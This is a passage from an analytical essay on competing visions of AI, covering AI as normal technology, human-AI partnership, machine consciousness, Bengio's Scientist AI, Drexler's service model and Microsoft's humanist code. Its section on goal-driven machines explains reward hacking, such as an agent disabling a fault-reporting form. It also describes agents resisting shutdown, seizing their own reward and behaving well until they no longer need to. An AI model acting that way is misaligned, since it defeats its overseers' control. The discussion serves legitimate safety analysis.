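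Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Engineers can test a bridge because they know roughly what loads it must carry. Nobody can list the equivalent conditions for a system that is supposed to do anything, so nobody can design adequate tests of what it should and should not do. A hospital can still test a general model on its own records before using it for one purpose, which partly answers the argument. Such testing works when one organisation controls how people use the model, but it works less well for a chatbot open to the public or an agent that will meet situations its developers did not foresee.

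Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI lasts because its meaning, uses, date and value all remain uncertain, so its promoters can revise one promise without giving up the rest. He calls this hype "deep". Ordinary hype about a technology, he argues, tends to end in disappointment when the product falls short, and a narrowly defined product such as insulin recovers from failure less easily than a vague one. In 2011, for example, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a forecast that no single outcome could refute. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest funding round by a private technology start-up at the time. Belsunces Gonçalves bases his theory on what AGI's leaders have said and written, so it may explain the investment but doesn't show that the resulting research is worse.

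Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that SpaceX's case to investors before its June 2026 share sale relied heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close. She describes AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Most published definitions require none of these traits, and her description makes the claim easy to mock.

### AI as normal technology

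Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give AGI less attention for a different reason. They think it is a poor guide to how AI will affect society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a new species. They described AI as a tool that people can and should control, and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

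They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use those products, and the use spreads through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first may take decades to change how most people live. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and seven to test it on patients. An AI that cut discovery to one year would shorten the process from eleven years to eight, and even instant discovery would leave seven. Little might therefore change for patients when a laboratory announced AGI, while a system well short of AGI could help them a great deal if somebody found a safe way to speed up the trials.

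Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

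Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who identify the obstacles and stop there. In the first group they include many AI executives and, to their surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics. For drugs, they would ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Making AGI the research goal directs little attention to such questions, although the answers may determine how much good the technology does.

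The comparison with electricity is more reassuring about benefits than about harms. A new drug has to pass through laboratories, regulators and hospitals, any of which can delay it. Someone who uses AI to attack a computer network doesn't depend on such institutions, so slow adoption elsewhere gives the victim little protection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that making AI systems behave as intended will not be enough to prevent such harms. They call for a range of defences, and think the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

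## Human-like machines or partners for people

Researchers disagreed about the purpose of intelligent machines long before anyone used the term AGI. Some wanted a machine that could do whatever a person can do. Others wanted computers that would help people think, so that the two together could do what neither could do alone.

### Thinking like people or performing like them

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer.

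In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish human-like intelligence, which means thinking as people do, from human-level intelligence, which means getting equally good results but may involve thinking in another way. They point out that neither implies the other. A pocket calculator is far above human level at multiplication but doesn't multiply as we do. A program that modelled how a six-year-old adds, including the mistakes, would be human-like but well below an adult's level.

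The Dartmouth proposal described its goal mostly in terms of performance. The National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) quotes a passage that defines the problem as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent in a person. Decades later Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, interviewed McCarthy for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012) and spoke of using computers to "imitate intelligence". McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He saw intelligence as the ability to do certain things, whether the one doing them was "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

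In a 2005 paper quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do would measure progress. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers the employment test harder than Goertzel's proposed test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

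Paid jobs are a good target because they are varied and somebody has judged each one worth paying for. A machine that could do them all could take over dull and dangerous work and make most goods cheaper. Nilsson wanted one general system that people could teach, much as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than a separate program for each job.

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* gives a reason to doubt that such a test would predict a machine's usefulness. New technology often changes how people organise the work instead of doing the job as a person would. Online shops, for example, reduced the need for cashiers without a machine that could work a till.

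In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued for copying human methods as well as human results. One of their examples is Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A DeepMind program learned the game through 924 hours of play, while a professional gamer practised for about two hours. The program reached less than 10% of the gamer's performance. A later version reached 83%, but after its first two hours it still played barely better than at random. Two of the researchers watched a two-minute video of expert play and matched the gamer's average score within about 20 minutes of practice.

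Lake and colleagues attribute this speed to the knowledge and abilities people have before they start playing. Infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and they understand that other people have goals. People also build models of cause and effect, recombine familiar parts into new ideas, and get better at learning. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points, while the program would have needed retraining.

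A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people had years of experience and the program started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since machines would also need rich prior knowledge. But a machine may be able to get that knowledge differently from people, as GPT-6 Astra did by pre-training on text before it played the games of ARC-AGI-3.

Lake and colleagues called it "perfectly reasonable" to build AI that doesn't imitate people, and quoted a textbook's remark that human flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds.

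### Computers as partners

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, proposed a different relationship. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed in the fig, the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the two thrive together.

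His evidence came from a record he tried to keep, in the spring and summer of 1957, of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours, or told an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. Once, he needed several hours to put the results of six experiments on speech into comparable form, and only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He also admitted that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they required.

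Licklider knew that one person was a poor sample. But if his figure was right, a computer that did all the preparation would give him time for nearly seven times as much real thinking. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations the program had no routine for. Computers would search, calculate, simulate and plot.

He did not expect this arrangement to last, because he thought machines might well outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day. He noted that a program was already proving geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and making similar mistakes. A study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking alone before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", but he expected those years to be the most creative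 in human history.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was interested in how tools change the people who use them. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he argued that people's ability to solve problems depends on their language, tools, methods and training as well as their brains. To demonstrate this, he tied a brick to a pencil and showed how much it slowed writing. If every pencil were that heavy, people would write less and probably think differently. By the same reasoning, a much better tool could let people attempt problems they would otherwise avoid. His laboratory later developed the computer mouse.

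Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, updated this tradition in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*. He argues that a system can be highly automated and still leave people in control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman would rather call AI systems "supertools" than teammates, partly because he thinks people should remain responsible for what the systems do.

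The camera is an easy case, because photographers can see at once whether they like the result. Someone who asks an AI agent to write a large program can still interrupt it at any moment, but may not understand the code well enough to know when to stop it.

The human-like vision and the partnership vision also overlap. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) adapts the title of the earlier paper by Lake and colleagues and shares one of its authors, Joshua Tenenbaum. Collins and colleagues want a "thought partner" that understands its user, that the user can understand, and that shares an accurate picture of the world with the user. A chess tutor, for instance, needs to know why a beginner missed the best move as well as what the move was. They doubt that training on ever more human text will reliably produce such a partner. They propose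 giving it explicit models of the task and the user, but they do not show that these would work better than what a large model learns for itself.

Agüera y Arcas takes symbiosis further in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, arguing that life and intelligence have grown more complex largely through mergers. The mitochondria that power our cells, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. He regards human intelligence as already collective, and AI as a further development of it rather than a rival. But mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live independently. Some economists worry that a merger with AI could likewise leave people with little independence, even if it succeeds as a whole.

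### The Turing Trap

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that pursuing human-like AI could trap most people in powerlessness. His argument begins with bargaining power. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $40 an hour. If a machine can do the same work for $15 an hour, the employer has no reason to pay the worker more than $15. But if the machine needs a worker to run it and raises that worker's output to $70 an hour for the same $15, the employer would lose $55 for every hour the job went undone, so the worker can ask for a raise. The size of the raise depends on how easily the employer could find another worker.

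If machines replace most labour, income and decision-making pass to the people who control the machines. Everyone else then has less political power to demand a share of the wealth or change the rules. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who lose this power also lose the means to regain it.

He thinks three groups have too much incentive to replace workers. Researchers like to use human performance as a benchmark. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working. Governments, including the US government, often tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Employers also keep the savings from automation, while other people bear much of the cost.

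Brynjolfsson argues that society loses wealth this way too. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and tunics, but no vaccines or jet engines. Living standards have risen since then mostly because people learned to make things that nobody could make before.

The distinction between replacing and helping people is less clear in practice. Translation software helps a traveller and replaces an interpreter. A tool that lets one accountant do the work of three may put two accountants out of work, unless lower prices bring in enough new clients. Brynjolfsson accepts that automation can do a lot of good, and his argument is about the balance between replacing people and helping them. Telling engineers to build assistants would not be enough to avoid the trap, because employers decide how many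 workers to keep.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The case for partnership depends partly on whether people and machines perform better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

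Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

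In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because chance errors tend to inflate the higher of two measured scores. In the 2026 analysis, it also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

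In the 2024 analysis, the benefit of combining people and AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team found a similar difference using the same experimental design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

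These results mainly concern systems in which an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way, and only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour did better, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

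In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when a human and a machine together outperform either one alone. This depends on how often each corrects the other's mistakes. Suppose a doctor and an AI examine the same 100 scans. Both are right about 60, only the AI is right about 25, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about 5. Alone, the AI scores 85 and the doctor 70. If they keep every answer they agree on, their score as a team depends on how they settle the 35 scans they disagree about.

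Suppose the doctor correctly overrules the AI on 6 of the 10 scans it gets wrong, and wrongly overrules it on 4 of the 25 it gets right. The team scores 60 + 6 + 21, or 87, which is more than either the doctor or the AI scores alone. If the doctor wrongly overrules the AI on 8 of the 25 instead, the team scores 83, which is less than the AI scores alone. If the doctor always defers to the AI, the team scores 85, the same as the AI alone.

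Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. Teams could still outperform both the person and the AI working alone when people trusted the AI somewhat too much, provided that the two tended to make different mistakes.

### What happened in chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any combination of people and programs. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by programs playing alone, using Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge the moves. Even at its height, the partnership between people and programs was not clearly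 better on every measure. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for keeping their errors small.

Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports that some observers thought people no longer added anything to a chess program's play in games of ninety minutes a side, but still helped when players had a day for each move. One of the human's main jobs was to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice too.

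People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers freely and think about a move for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game he rejected a move that both a respected book and the programs of the time recommended. His alternative led to a winning endgame too far ahead for those programs to calculate.

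Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ended in 2022, with only two wins in 16 games. One came because his opponent apparently recorded a move wrongly, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in the final's other 120 games. Edwards blames powerful new programs based on neural networks for making wins so rare. People may still contribute a little, and a forum post, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, suggests that they help by telling the computer which openings to examine more deeply.

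Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. Chess shows that a partnership can lose its value within a few years. But perfect play probably leads to a draw, so once both sides play almost perfectly, no partner, human or machine, can add much. The rules also define exactly what counts as winning. Much human work has no such limit on how well it can be done, and people often disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

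### When the machine is better at every part

An AI can be better than a person on average and still benefit from that person's help. In the example of the 100 scans, the AI was 15 points ahead, yet the doctor was right about 10 scans that the AI got wrong. If a later AI gets those 10 right as well, the doctor can no longer improve the team's score by settling disagreements.

The doctor may still have information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg can make a better prediction than the formula. This advantage comes from information rather than skill, so it disappears once the AI has the same information.

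Economists also reply that people can be useful even alongside a machine that does everything better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or answer 20 letters, while a person can write one report or answer 10 letters. In the time it takes to answer one letter, the machine could write half a report, but the person could write only a tenth of one. If machine time is scarce, the person should answer the letters and leave the machine to write reports.

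By this argument, people will always have useful work, but they may not earn a decent wage. If the machine costs $2 an hour to run and there are plenty of machines, it can answer 10 letters for $1. An employer would then pay a person who answers 10 letters an hour no more than $1 for that hour, and less if somebody had to check the person's work. People could therefore remain partners to machines in the economist's sense and still fall into Brynjolfsson's trap.

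People may also keep the role of setting goals, which has little to do with skill. Licklider expected them to do this "at least in the early years". If a patient chooses a shorter but more comfortable life over a longer one, more accurate predictions of survival cannot show that the choice was wrong. An AI could help the patient understand the options, and might even predict the choice, but that would not give it the right to choose.

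Law, ethics or safety may also require a person to approve a decision or to be able to stop the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases it makes sense to ask whether AI helps people, even if the AI would score higher alone. A society may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep a person as a safeguard.

A safeguard works only if the person can still recognise a mistake, and the dominance trap suggests that people may not use this ability when the machine seems most reliable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a scientific team should determine when people and AI should judge separately before communicating, and when a physical experiment should settle a disagreement. Separate judgements would at least keep people in practice, though someone would have to pay for work that the machine could have done alone.

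## Machines without consciousness or aims of their own

People can oversee a machine more easily if it isn't trying to evade their control. Some researchers therefore want to build highly capable AI that has no aims of its own. Others want to avoid building conscious AI, meaning AI that has subjective experience. These proposals are distinct because having aims doesn't imply having experiences, or vice versa. They are easy to confuse because people have both.

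A chess program chooses its moves to win, and hardly anyone thinks it experiences anything. We can also imagine a mind that sees colours and hears sounds but wants nothing. The dangers differ too, because an unconscious agent can break into a computer network, while a conscious machine that only answers questions might suffer without harming anyone.

### Consciousness and the living body

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks we expect intelligent machines to become conscious partly because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans.

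His own account starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its mistakes. Some of those signals come from inside the body, such as those about heartbeat and temperature. The brain has to predict and regulate these to keep the body alive, and Seth thinks that emotions, and the basic feeling of being alive, are what this regulation feels like. He traces the need for it to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. A computer program does not have to maintain its hardware in this way. An engineer can pause it for a week or copy it to another machine, whereas a brain has no clean division between software and hardware, because its activity keeps changing its structure.

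The opposing view, computational functionalism, holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version of this view with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals in the same circumstances. You would behave exactly as before and insist that red still looked vivid. If your experience had been fading during the replacement, you would be badly wrong about it without any fault in your reasoning, which Chalmers finds implausible.

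Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does, since a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry and its need for energy. A functionalist can reply that the chip has to copy only what affects other neurons, though nobody yet knows how much of the chemistry that includes. Seth also uses the old comparison that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculation does give a real answer, so the comparison supports his case only if we already know that consciousness is more like rain than arithmetic.

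In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers Seth's approach indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. This is a serious difficulty, because engineers could try to build any property that isn't unique to life. *Steam-engine naturalism* also criticises Seth's argument, but overstates it as an attempt to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness. Seth is open to consciousness in unusual AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive", as the essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes.

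### Looking for signs of consciousness

If computation can be enough for consciousness, researchers can check whether a machine performs the right kind. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, including Bengio, proposed checking for 14 "indicator properties" drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that broadcasts it to all of them. To have the indicators from this theory, a machine would need specialised modules, a shared workspace with limited room, a way to broadcast its contents to every module, and attention that depends on what the system is doing. Other theories supply further indicators, such as the ability to tell reliable perceptions from noise.

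Butlin and his colleagues assess whether a system is conscious by how it works rather than by what it says about itself, because a language model trained on human descriptions of experience can produce such descriptions whether or not it has any experience. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of 2023, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the indicators of consciousness.

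Their method takes computational functionalism as a working assumption. If Seth is right, a machine could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that computation suffices for consciousness, and a 20% chance that a particular machine is conscious if it does. The chance that the machine is conscious is then about 10%, assuming it could not be conscious if computation does not suffice.

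One of the 14 indicators is agency (learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals). Seth's theory also connects feeling with an organism's effort to stay alive. So a machine without aims may be less likely to be conscious, though it could be in principle.

### Reasons to avoid conscious machines

Some philosophers think we should avoid making conscious machines even if we can. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that to suffer, a system must be conscious, have a model of itself, experience some of its states as bad, and be unable to recognise the self-model as only a model, so that it cannot distance itself from the bad state. A machine that met these conditions might suffer in ways we would not recognise, and its owner could easily copy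 it. If a machine has a 10% chance of being able to suffer, making a million copies creates a 10% chance that a million machines can suffer.

But the moratorium is hard to apply because researchers disagree about which designs risk creating consciousness. Depending on how strictly it is read, it might stop much ordinary AI research or nothing at all.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, is more concerned with what we would owe to such machines. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people should treat robots as property and should not build any to which they would have moral obligations. Despite its title, the paper does not defend mistreating beings that can suffer. Bryson argues that designers choose what a robot is like, so they can avoid creating such obligations. For instance, if a robot's memories are backed up elsewhere, a firefighter need not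 hesitate to save a person instead. She also warns that treating machines as persons lets manufacturers shift responsibility onto them. Her advice works best if designers know how to avoid making robots conscious, and the dispute between Seth and the functionalists leaves it uncertain whether they do.

A machine could cause social trouble merely by seeming conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that we must build AI for people and not "to be a person". In a passage that Willison quotes, he worries that people will believe in the illusion of consciousness so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Digital Watch's *Mustafa Suleyman warns against building seemingly conscious AI* lists some of the traits that produce the illusion, including fluent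 speech, memory of past conversations and claims to have experiences. Suleyman wants companies to build systems that don't claim to have experiences or suggest that they suffer or wish to live independently.

In a newspaper version of the argument, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) called the debate about whether AI can truly be conscious a distraction. But in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) says that AIs are not conscious and calls them "internally hollow". He criticises Anthropic, whose constitution for its model Claude describes questions about the model's consciousness as "deeply uncertain". He argues that a system that has learned to think it may be conscious, and may deserve rights, could become impossible to control.

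That concern about control is reasonable even if nobody knows whether the model is conscious, because training can affect how a system acts regardless of what it feels. But Suleyman's certainty goes beyond the evidence. If companies train every model to deny having experiences, we will learn as little from the denials as we now learn from models' claims to have them. A company could instead train a model to accept correction while leaving the question of consciousness open.

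### The danger of machines with goals

Bengio is mainly concerned with what machines do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build general agents with superhuman abilities until they know how to make them safe. This is a reason not to pursue AGI, at least in the form the leading companies want.

The argument begins with the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. If engineers reward an agent for reducing the number of reported software faults, it may disable the reporting form. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to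 the right-hand end. It had behaved perfectly in training, so testing it on more levels of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

Some subgoals help with almost any goal. An agent cannot finish most jobs after it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and influence are useful for most goals too. A sufficiently capable agent might also take control of its own reward, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking back control. If it were still weaker than its developers, its best strategy could be to behave well until it no longer needed to.

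Some people hope to make bargains with such machines. Bengio and colleagues reply that bargains tend to last when each side can hurt the other or needs something from it. They compare a superhuman agent to an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same place.

Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood of a catastrophe is unknown. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when a harm would be extreme and its probability can't be estimated. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence. Such surveys cannot measure the risk of something that has never happened, but they show that the worry is common among specialists. A supporter of AGI can answer that delay also harms people, such as those who die of diseases that AI might have cured. Bengio and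 colleagues therefore try to show that we could have most of the benefits without building agents.

### Scientist AI

Their proposed alternative, called Scientist AI, has two main parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would explain what people say and do instead of imitating them or trying to please them. It could therefore describe how a liar behaves without lying itself.

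Suppose the world model contains two theories about a new drug, initially given equal probability. The laboratory results had a 7% chance of occurring if the first theory is true and a 3% chance if the second is. By Bayes' rule, the first theory now has a probability of 70% and the second 30%. If the drug harms 1% of patients under the first theory and 40% under the second, the inference machine should estimate the risk to a patient as 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%.

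This makes the system useful as a guardrail on an agent. Before the agent acts, the inference machine estimates the probability of harm, and an ordinary program blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit that people have set. A 2024 paper by Bengio and several of the same colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, considered a more cautious rule, which judges an action by a pessimistic but still plausible theory. In the drug example, this rule would use the 40% figure. The limit has to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If each action carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of harm, an agent that takes a million actions has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

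Bengio and colleagues write that scientists could also use the system to speed up their research, and that AI researchers could use it to work out how to build more capable systems safely.

Leaving out an explicit goal would not guarantee that the system had none, because training might produce one by accident. The plan includes several precautions against this:

- The training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after the system answers, so the system earns nothing by influencing events.
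- The objective has a single best solution, namely the correct probabilities. If many solutions were equally good, some of them could conceal an aim.
- The system keeps no lasting memory that would let it pursue a plan from one question to the next.
- People can ask about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it cannot make its own forecasts come true.

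The last precaution can make forecasts wrong once people hear them. For example, a bank that would probably survive if nobody heard the forecast may fail if customers read it as a warning and withdraw their money.

Bengio and colleagues also think that more computing power makes agents more dangerous but should make a Scientist AI safer, by bringing its probabilities closer to the correct ones. However, the guarantee of correct probabilities holds only in the limit of infinite computing power. Any real system will only approximate them, and its worst errors could concern the rare, unfamiliar actions that a guardrail most needs to catch.

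The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it offers no evidence that a Scientist AI would match the ability of ordinary language models. The plan's stages include quicker, less ambitious safeguards for use if AGI arrives before the full system is ready. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop Scientist AI.

### Many services instead of one agent

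K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had proposed another way to do without a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems, each performing a limited task. One might design a chip, another test the design, and a third estimate its cost. The collection would be comprehensive because it would include services that develop new services. In principle, people could get superhuman help with any task, and even automate AI research, without building a general agent with aims of its own.

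Drexler pointed out that in ordinary engineering, a service already has a limited job, budget and deadline, and finishing the job doesn't require it to survive or gain power. This is a good answer to the assumption that superintelligence must be one enormous mind. But language models have since blurred the boundaries between services. The same model can design a chip, test it and estimate its cost, and a harness can set several copies of the model to work on one open-ended goal. A company may therefore sell separate AI services that all run on a single general system.

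Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argues that governments should prevent anyone from building autonomous general systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reinterprets AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the most dangerous systems would combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to keep building "Tool AI" such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable in one field but has no autonomy, and self-driving cars, which have considerable autonomy but can only drive. He wants them not to combine all three properties, because the resulting system could replace people across most of their work and escape their control.

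Because he doubts that companies will hold back voluntarily, he proposes legal limits on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. He would also impose strict liability on developers who combine the three properties. A cap is practical because officials can measure computing power more easily than autonomy, but it limits ability only roughly. If researchers find methods that need far less computation, a system under the cap could be as dangerous as those the cap was meant to prevent. This risk should especially concern anyone who thinks that scale alone will not produce AGI.

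### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has adopted part of this outlook. An earlier agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research or training models above a certain size, according to Fortune (2025). After the two companies renegotiated, Suleyman announced a new team in November 2025. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes the team's goal as extremely advanced AI that always works "in service of" people. He wants systems that focus on particular problems and have limited autonomy, and he rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) nevertheless presented the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in that race.

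Both descriptions are partly true. Suleyman says the team's mission is to build the "safest, most capable systems" that keep people in control. His main example of a specialised superintelligence is MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, while doctors diagnosed about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital. MAI-DxO is also a harness that coordinates general language models, so only part of it is specialised. Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and feel supported, is not limited to one field. A supportive companion that remembers its user would also have some of the traits that he says make AI seem conscious.

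Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company as saying that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste". The code's overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises its main rules. Microsoft's models must not expand their own goals, hide their reasoning, or resist correction and shutdown by authorised people. Any system they delegate work to must obey limits at least as strict. Customers and users cannot override the bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep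 Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, under the code, a model that breaks a rule has failed even if it completes its task.

The rules about delegation show that Microsoft expects its models to act as agents. It wants to restrain their autonomy, whereas Bengio would rather build systems that have no goals. Microsoft is not giving up great capability either, and predicts in the code that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

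Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models when it opened a six-week public consultation. It planned to publish a revision in late 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. Even then, writing a rule against resisting shutdown will be much easier than training a model to obey it in unfamiliar situations. Some rules will also have drawbacks. A ban on writing code that exploits security flaws would hinder defenders, who often write such code to prove that a flaw is real.

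### Can systems without goals compete?

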